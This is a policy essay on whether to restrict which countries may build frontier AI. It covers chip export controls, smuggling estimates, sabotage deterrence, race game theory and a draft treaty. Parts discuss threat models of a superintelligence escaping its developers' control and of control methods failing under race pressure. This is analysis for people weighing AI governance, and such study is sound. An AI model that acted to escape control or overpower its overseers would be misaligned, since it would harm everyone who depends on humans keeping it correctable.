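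If Anthropic pauses for six weeks and Google does not, the first superintelligence may arrive just as soon, though a different company may build it. The pause still helps if Anthropic would otherwise have been first, or if Anthropic publishes safety methods that Google then uses.

Amodei hopes competition can also make companies safer, in what he calls a "race to the top". He says that when new employees chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that the safety standard it is aiming for is still far too low.

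Companies also have commercial reasons to keep going. Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, according to Quartz. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier". But agreement between two chief executives does not bind Google, Meta or xAI, and antitrust law may prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down.

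Amodei therefore wants the government to allow limited cooperation on safety, and Congress to set a common speed limit. In Gan's model, a common limit removed most of the risk, which suggests that such a law could help a great deal. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check, and that established companies would end up writing the rules. Good legislation might limit these problems, but companies can't solve the problem of competition between them by each promising to be careful.

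### How a country gets its lead

Tegmark objects to the race itself. He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that in a "suicide race" both lose massively if either reaches the finish. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If a coalition of democracies races, he expects China to race too, and both to cut corners.

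This conclusion depends on how difficult alignment is. If a careful developer could solve it with nine extra months, the leader could win safely and the race would not be suicidal. Tegmark acknowledges that Amodei and Aschenbrenner take loss of control seriously but, unlike him, expect to avoid it. One commenter on his post suggests that they really disagree about whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule more could reasonably support the coalition even if it made loss of control somewhat more likely.

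Tegmark's criticism of "scaling quickly" is strong even if alignment is only moderately difficult, because speeding up increases a country's lead without giving the world more time for safety work. Suppose the United States would build a superintelligence in 2030 and China in 2031. If chip controls delayed China until 2032, the American lead would grow from one year to two, and the United States could wait until 2032 without falling behind. If the United States instead hurried and was ready by 2029, its lead would also be two years, but it would still have to finish its safety work by 2031.

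Amodei's 2026 proposals largely answer this objection, because he now wants to keep China behind while American developers slow down. The objection still partly applies as long as Anthropic and its rivals keep trying to overtake one another.

### When a bigger lead helps

A developer will spend no more time on safety than the shortest of three periods: its lead over foreign rivals, its lead over domestic rivals that no law restrains, and the delay that its owners and government will accept. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead of China and two months ahead of its nearest American rival, but its owners and government will accept a delay of only six weeks. It will spend six weeks on safety. If stricter chip controls extended its lead over China to fifteen months, it would still spend six weeks, unless the longer lead made its owners and government willing to accept a longer delay.

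Suppose a law held every American developer to the same limits and the government would accept a year's delay. The developers could then spend nine months on safety if China were nine months behind, and the full year if it were fifteen months behind.

In the first case, the chip controls make it more likely that an American company will build the first superintelligence, but they don't make that company more careful. In the second, they allow three months of safety work, which would be valuable if alignment takes a year or two but would help very little if it takes decades.

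## Can a country behind the frontier still cause a catastrophe?

A country that can't build today's frontier AI may be able to match it in a few years, because the computing power needed for any given capability keeps falling. It could do so sooner with a copied model or smuggled chips. It could also do serious harm with AI well short of AGI, although that would be misuse rather than loss of control.

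### How a capability gets cheaper

Better algorithms and data reduce the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model to a given capability. If a model with some dangerous ability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train now, and the requirement falls threefold each year, then after three years it will be 27 times smaller, at about 1.9 × 10²⁵. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted over 30 models at that scale, though some developers had made several of them.

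If the requirement fell sixfold a year, it would drop to GPT-4's scale in under two years and to about 2.3 × 10²⁴ after three. If it only halved each year, it would take more than four and a half years to drop to GPT-4's scale.

Researchers have to infer the rate of progress by comparing older and newer models that do equally well on some test. If the newer model's training data includes material that resembles the test, progress looks faster than it is. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs, so a developer with few chips would gain less from them. The rate could rise if AI takes over more of the research, or fall if researchers run out of easy improvements. It could also be lower for an excluded country than for the leaders if they keep their best methods secret.

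The leaders also benefit from better algorithms, and can use them to build more capable systems. Policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government may be able to keep a rival behind the frontier for a long time, but keeping it below a fixed level gets harder every year.

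Loss of control happens at a fixed level of capability, the point at which people can no longer switch a system off. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to reach that point. If a permitted country reaches it first and its superintelligence determines the outcome, the excluded country's progress makes no difference. But if the permitted country could build a superintelligence and decides it would be too dangerous, the excluded country may be able to build one a few years later.

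### Models that somebody else trained

An excluded country can download a published model instead of training its own. When a company publishes a model's weights, people all over the world make copies, and no government can recall them. According to Toner, developers usually keep new frontier models private, and comparable open models follow months or years later. She thinks the delay is valuable. But one country's restriction can't guarantee that delay, because developers elsewhere, including several in China, also publish weights.

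American export controls no longer cover model weights in general, because the November 2026 rule on rented computing removed that part of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Holland & Knight explain. The government can still issue an order to a particular company, as it did to Anthropic in June, but to be effective the order must come before the company publishes its weights.

Theft could end a lead even faster. A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to pay for training and needs only enough chips to run the model. Protection depends on the least secure developer with a frontier model, so a country with five such developers has five sets of weights to guard. The stolen model keeps any unintended goals it acquired in training, and the thief may monitor it less than its developer did. However, the thief doesn't get the staff and computing power that produced the model, and may fall behind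 again when the developer trains the next one, unless the stolen model is good enough at AI research to help build its own successor.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that export controls "can't keep up with a technology that's cheap to copy". This is largely true of finished models, but chips are physical goods that take enormous factories to make.

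### What China can buy legally

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and for most of that time it has blocked sales of its best ones. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is now two generations behind the company's leading chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse such sales and introduced a review of each application. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. The seller must also show that American buyers will not wait longer for their orders, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

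Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips under this policy, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered the H200 and a similar chip from AMD. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*).

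Far fewer chips seem to have reached mainland China. Erich Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered by November. Reuters reported that another 600,000 or so were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

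Beijing's import policy seems to have kept out most of the chips the bureau approved. An American restriction that depends on Beijing's refusal to buy is fragile, since Beijing could reverse that policy in a day.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have also obtained chips that the United States never agreed to sell them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing.

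Epoch made the estimate in two ways. The first method added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted or that auditors couldn't find, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and for unnoticed smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and got roughly 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sells, and gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the two methods are not fully independent because they use some of the same cases.

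Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total higher, at over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. That could mean as many as 1.5 million chips, but it has not published a count (Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*). Isabel Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though the records don't show what the shipments contained.

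Court cases give firmer but smaller numbers. In the largest case, prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They also describe shipments to China worth at least $510 million over a few weeks in 2025. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the two figures. The defendants have not been convicted.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. This was generally legal. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

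The November rule is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence starting at the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a contract among several buildings. It can also apply to chips already installed, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. It is too early to tell how well these measures work.

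If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents working together would complete the training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. Smugglers sold them to many buyers, so nobody could use them all at once, but a tenth of them in one place would finish in about seven months. Export controls have therefore probably not put a run of that size beyond China's reach. They do more to limit how many such runs and preliminary experiments Chinese developers can carry out.

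### Harm from systems short of AGI

A much smaller country or a terrorist group might use AI to attack a power grid or make a dangerous virus without ever training a frontier model. This would be misuse, and a restriction that failed to prevent it might still delay a misaligned superintelligence.

Toner accepts that AI could make such attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single success might kill millions. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep the necessary models from everyone else. She is responding to a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments to track advanced chips, developers to guard model weights closely, and models to have safeguards against helping attackers.

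Toner objects that helping an attacker requires only a fixed level of capability. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster, she says, can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive as they became less effective.

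Toner would rather use the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". During that period, governments and companies could strengthen the computer systems that run essential services, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. She still supports modestly delaying the spread of models, because that lengthens the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to put more effort into adaptation. It argued that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

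Defenders with better AI than their attackers are not always safe, because a defence does nothing until somebody installs it. A hospital with old software and no security staff could remain vulnerable for years after a company had developed the right tool. Toner makes this point in response to people who think better AI will keep defenders safe, though she agrees that it will sometimes help. She also admits that, if AI advances very quickly, the buffer may be too short.

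Toner says her argument is not about AI takeover. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there. She also thinks export controls could far more realistically limit how many countries can build the largest computing clusters than stop someone from running a few chips in a basement. Her article is therefore a poor source for the claim that restricting frontier AI is useless. But if somebody builds a superintelligence, her reasoning that a fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time would then apply to superintelligence too.

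### What makes exclusion possible

Restriction has some advantages as long as frontier AI needs enormous computing power. A single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the H200 chip for Nvidia, and China has no equal substitute. David Feith writes in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

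The controls also look more effective when China's computing power is compared with the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the computing power of leading AI chips at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and says this share has fallen over time. Including smuggled chips, which the figure leaves out and which Epoch's central estimate puts at about 3 per cent of the world's stock, would raise China's share to about 8 per cent.

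Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity. From the same court case over diverted servers, Grunewald gives the example of a firm in Bangkok that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of them. They would have needed over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have a capacity of only a few hundred, so an inspector could have asked where the firm planned to get the power. Governments could also require chips to report their location. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) says American policymakers increasingly favour this as a way to detect smuggling.

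Finally, the frontier keeps advancing, as the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If a superintelligence needs far more computing power than today's largest training runs, an excluded country has a much larger shortfall, and better algorithms will take longer to make up for it. But China may already have enough chips if a superintelligence needs little more than today's runs use.

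### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of restriction can point to nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine countries do. Five of the nine had tested a weapon before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later withdrew. The treaty isn't the only reason the number has stayed low, since American allies had less need for weapons of their own, but it very probably slowed the spread.

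This success took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The paper argues that enforcement was at least somewhat feasible because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for AI, and perhaps a tighter one while so few companies can make them. But a state can download a trained AI model, unlike enriched uranium, and the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability has fallen severalfold each year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not.

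The world can also tolerate less proliferation of superintelligence than of nuclear weapons. Four more countries acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty, and none has used them in war. If four excluded countries each built a superintelligence, the world would depend on all four keeping control of theirs. Deterrence discourages governments from launching missiles, but it doesn't help developers give a system the right goals.

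### How long a restriction could last

The example of falling training costs leads to a simple estimate. Suppose that a superintelligence needs G times as much computing as an excluded country can use when a permitted country is first able to build one. Each year the requirement falls by a factor r, and the excluded country's computing grows by a factor g. The excluded country catches up after

ln G / ln(r × g)

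years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the result for several starting gaps and combined rates.

| Starting gap (G) | Closing twofold a year | Closing threefold a year | Closing sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

If, for example, the computing required falls threefold each year and the excluded country doubles its computing, the gap shrinks sixfold a year. A country in China's position is probably nearer the top row, so chip controls might hold it back for one to three years. A country with only a thousandth of the necessary computing might need four to ten years. These periods would be longer if the leaders kept their algorithms secret or if governments stopped most smuggling and rental, and shorter if China began making good chips in large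 numbers.

None of these figures applies if somebody publishes or steals the weights, because any country with enough chips could then run the superintelligence almost immediately. Otherwise, if a permitted country could build a superintelligence but chose not to, an excluded country would be able to build one after roughly the time in the table.

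## Can excluding countries add to the danger?

An excluded country could spend far more on catching up, or attack the leader's data centres before the leader finishes, instead of waiting until a superintelligence becomes cheap enough to build. Either response could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had tried to exclude that country. In that case, even the strong conclusion that restriction leaves the risk unchanged would be too favourable to restriction.

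### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) criticises the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence before its rivals, as it did with the atomic bomb. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended such a programme for AGI. A country can restrict its rivals without racing, but many people who want to keep China behind also want the United States to build superintelligence first.

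In the paper, Katzke and Futerman grant their opponents two premises without defending either. The first is that a superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over every other state, even one with nuclear weapons. The second is that states know this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who uses these premises to justify a race must also accept some unwelcome consequences.

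The most immediate danger is war. If Beijing shared these beliefs and saw the United States pulling ahead, it would expect an American superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. It would have to act before the Americans finished, because nothing would work afterwards. An all-out nuclear war would be as bad for China as losing the race, but a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories might seem worth the risk. The paper cites a war game in which countries that fell behind in such a race regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

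According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could race without a serious risk of war only if one of these conditions held:

- Its rivals don't realise what a superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing, and there is no need to beat them.
- It keeps the project secret. This would be very hard, given the data centres, electricity and staff involved, and Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project.
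- Its rivals think they can still win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

A wider lead gives an excluded country less hope of winning and more reason to attack, which counts against the argument from the lead. Better security makes this worse in one respect, because it prevents thefts of the leader's weights that would destroy its lead but also give the spies' government less reason to send missiles.

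Even if the leader avoids a war, it still has to control what it builds. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its owner. The system would have to be far ahead of every other AI to bring a decisive advantage, which probably means that progress had become extremely fast. Developers would then have little time to test whether control methods that worked on one system still worked on the next, and they would be tempted to skip the test to stay ahead in the race.

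Suppose the United States wins the race and keeps control of its AI. The few people in command of the system, whether in a company or a government agency, would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country as the United States had over China. That would make a coup much easier. This risk is domination by people rather than loss of control to the AI, but it weakens the claim that a race would protect democracy.

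### Why rivals might still hold back

Many supporters of racing think the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman reply that a race this dangerous is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these values for each outcome.

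| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Let x be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10x on average and racing is worth 1 + x, so a country should hold back if x is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent. A country can therefore strongly suspect that its rival will race and still do best by holding back. But this result depends on how much better mutual restraint is than the alternatives. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, the country needs to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold back.

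Chip controls change these values differently for each side. They make restraint safer for the leader, because a rival that cheats has less computing power. If holding back alone is worth 0.5 to the leader instead of 0, its threshold falls from 11 per cent to about 6. For the excluded country, mutual restraint may mean staying behind permanently. If that cuts the value of mutual restraint from 10 to 3, the excluded country's threshold rises to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they fit the model by Roussel and colleagues in which a leader pauses while the country behind it races.

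Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could decide to build superintelligence despite knowing the danger. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the government doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an escape, it will build. An agreement could change that decision by bringing the 20 per cent below 10, even if some chance of cheating remained.

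### Without a decisive advantage

Much of this assumes that a superintelligence would win wars. Fearon doubts this, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) in *Against racing to AGI*. They point out that even if very advanced AI could overwhelm a country with today's systems, it might not overwhelm one whose AI was only slightly worse. A country might need to be many generations ahead, and such a lead would be hard to get, partly because other countries could steal the AI. In 2025 most AI companies were at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale whose top level would stop a determined theft by a major state. A country could also need huge numbers of drones and other weapons, which better software alone would not provide.

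If there is no decisive advantage, a rival has much less reason to strike first, and the leader has much less reason to race. The people in charge of the winning system would also have less power over their own country. But some of the danger of war remains, because governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could prompt an attack even if one were technically impossible.

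The danger of losing control depends less on the military assumption, because a superintelligence could escape and do enormous harm without being able to disarm a nuclear power quickly. Racing would add to this danger even if the prize were only money or prestige. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubled the speed of development, safety researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next. Tests that show a system is dangerous are also of little use if its developer feels unable to stop.

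Aligned AI would not remove every risk. The paper describes how rapid change could disrupt one institution after another until society could no longer recover. People could also hand over more and more decisions to obedient systems, because anyone who refused would lose out to competitors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also make their case with a prisoner's dilemma. At first, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

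This supports their case less than it seems to. With their revised numbers, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. Their case also depends on their claim that a country that holds back makes its rival more likely to hold back too. Suppose the rival holds back 80 per cent of the time if the country does, and 20 per cent of the time if the country races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 on average and racing only 1.4. Their case therefore depends heavily on whether China is already set on racing or is responding to what the United States does.

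### How China has responded

The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little public evidence, in its leaders' statements or its spending, that China was racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from it. OpenAI, for example, has argued that certain rules on copyrighted training data would hurt America's chances against China.

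In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave further reasons to think that no race was under way. Governments had invested little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. This evidence is less reassuring since the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they did not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They added that the United States would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China if it had been racing consistently.

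Some evidence does suggest that China may be seeking superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about it. Chinese companies have worked around the chip controls, and Beijing has held back imports of the H200 to help its own chip industry. This shows that China wants to be strong in AI and independent of American suppliers. It is weaker evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, since a country doing that would have had good reason to buy every H200 on offer. China could still have a secret programme that public statements would not reveal.

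It is even harder to say how much of this behaviour is a response to exclusion, because nobody can observe what China would have done without the chip controls. It might have built up its chip industry anyway. The responses so far have been mainly economic, which suggests that chip controls at their present strength don't provoke the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. This is only modestly reassuring, because their argument is about the moment when a rival thinks it is about to lose permanently.

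Exclusion may also make China suspicious of proposals to slow down. When Amodei suggested pacing AI development while keeping chips from China, Beijing reportedly dismissed his plan as a Cold War script. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why, if both countries face the same danger and both must show restraint, only China should be denied chips.

The controls have not prevented the US and Chinese governments from talking. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could be useful if an escaped system in one country looked like an attack to the other, but it is much harder for the two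 governments to agree to hold back on AI than to agree to talk.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country could also restrain its rival by threatening to wreck the rival's AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each superpower watches the other's projects. If one tries to gain dominance, the other can secretly tamper with its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Since each expects this, neither tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the superpowers are already close to this situation.

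On this argument, a rival has reason to stop a reckless project whether the builder would lose control of its system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate others. Hendrycks and colleagues are particularly worried about AI taking over AI research. If that made progress ten times as fast, a decade's development would take a year. They expect a builder that pressed ahead at full speed to lose control by default.

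*Superintelligence Strategy* reserves nonproliferation, the part of its plan that Toner criticises, for terrorists and small pariah states. China and the United States would both keep building AI under the threat of sabotage. The paper rejects an American project to monopolise superintelligence because satellites would easily spot it and China would not wait for the result. It also rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

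Deterrence might backfire. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if data centres became very hard to hack, a government might have nothing left to threaten but missiles. It might also fire them at the wrong building because of bad intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside. This would make mistakes rarer and less deadly, but a missile strike on a remote data centre in a nuclear-armed country would still be an attack on that country. An unrestrained race could also lead to war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say which course is more dangerous.

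Nobody knows whether a government would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, especially if their leaders consider superintelligence science fiction. They think that might change if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But it didn't, although China had no bomb to retaliate with until 1964. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* questions whether deterrence can restrain a winner-takes-all race, because a state may fear losing its sovereignty more than it fears destruction.

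Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary. Researchers would still know how to build better algorithms after sabotage destroyed a training run. As the computing needed for a given capability falls, developers will be able to use smaller and less conspicuous data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore see deterrence as a way to slow dangerous projects while people work on better safeguards. They add that states under constant threat might train AI to seek power over their enemies, although states would probably do some of this anyway.

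Exclusion could make loss of control more likely even without an attack, as a comparison with the Cold War suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control if the alternative were defeat. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A government can keep to Compton's standard if it is sure its rival would spare it, but may not think it can if it expects to be subjugated.

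### Would faster development be steadier?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the usual fear of an AI race is misplaced. In her chapter of a collection written with colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when no government knows how far its rivals have got or what they intend. Each assumes the worst and prepares for it, which alarms the others. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

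Kreps would prefer to get through this period quickly, as long as governments can follow one another's progress. They could track it through published test results, the size of data centres and what developers disclose about their models. Once AGI arrived, it might help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Governments and companies could run separate simulations in a common format, without revealing how their systems worked. She admits that a state could lose out by opening up while its rival hides its progress, and that China might prefer secrecy.

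Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, expects speed to make developers careless. He says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written policies that let them relax safeguards if a competitor did. Companies had sometimes waited many months to release finished models, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. He attributes some of the change to better procedures and some to competition.

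Kreps makes a stronger case for openness than for speed. Governments could publish test results and disclose large data centres while going slowly. She also expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage expected AI that could do almost any computer-based work by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, there is no long period of uncertainty to cut short. Kreps treats AGI as a prediction tool that sometimes makes mistakes, and her argument is about wars between states. It gives little reason to think that a faster race would produce fewer misaligned systems.

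Restrictions that rely on secrecy have a drawback. When a government hides its models and research to protect a lead, its rivals have to guess how large the lead is. They may panic if they overestimate it, or see no need for an agreement if they underestimate it.

### Which restrictions provoke most

On this reasoning, the most provocative policy is one that leads a nuclear-armed rival to expect that it will soon be powerless. An American state project to win military dominance through superintelligence would do this, as would the coalition that Amodei proposed in 2024. Katzke and Futerman cite his essay as a good reason for China and Russia to worry. A coalition with the same members and chips could be less alarming if it used its lead to slow down and its rivals believed that it would.

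Chip controls are less provocative because they slow the excluded country without requiring anyone to race. Even Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage over China without rushing to superintelligence. The controls also give the United States something to bargain with. It could offer to relax them step by step as China accepted limits on its largest training runs, and restore them if China cheated. This is probably the best case for chip controls as a safety measure, but it works only if the United States is willing to give up some of its lead and accept similar limits itself. If it insists on a permanent lead, it has much less to offer, and Salib's prediction that China will refuse looks right.

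Bans on access by nationality, such as the order of June 2026, are unlikely to start a war, but they can obstruct safety work because foreign researchers can't look for faults in models they aren't allowed to use. Controls aimed at terrorists are the easiest to combine with cooperation, since neither China nor the United States wants a cult to build a biological weapon. A licensing treaty could also provoke relatively little hostility if China were one of the licensed builders. But it would then leave at least two rival builders, so it would remove less of the risk that comes from having several.

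These restrictions don't have to cover knowledge about alignment. No government benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so the United States can keep its best chips and still share methods that make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. Sharing gets harder when a method for controlling a model also makes it more useful, because a government that shares the method may lose part of its lead.

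## What would a restriction on builders need beside it?

A restriction binds only the excluded countries, so anyone worried about loss of control would want something to bind the permitted ones too. Researchers, campaigners and politicians have drafted several plans to do this, which differ over who may build, what rules the builders must follow, and how to stop everyone else.

### MIRI's draft agreement

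The most detailed plan comes from the Technical Governance Team at Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty in fifteen articles. The treaty would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence until researchers knew how to do so safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far higher than the risks governments tolerate from nuclear power or anything else, and they don't try to prove that alignment will fail.

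The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. An Executive Council, at first just those two countries, would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would carry out inspections, keep records and adjust the limits as AI changed.

The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

- Below 10²² operations, a developer needs no approval.
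- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over its code and data for review and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Anyone who trains an existing model further may use at most 10²³ operations.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and training GPT-4 probably took about twenty times the legal maximum. People could keep using models that already exist. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

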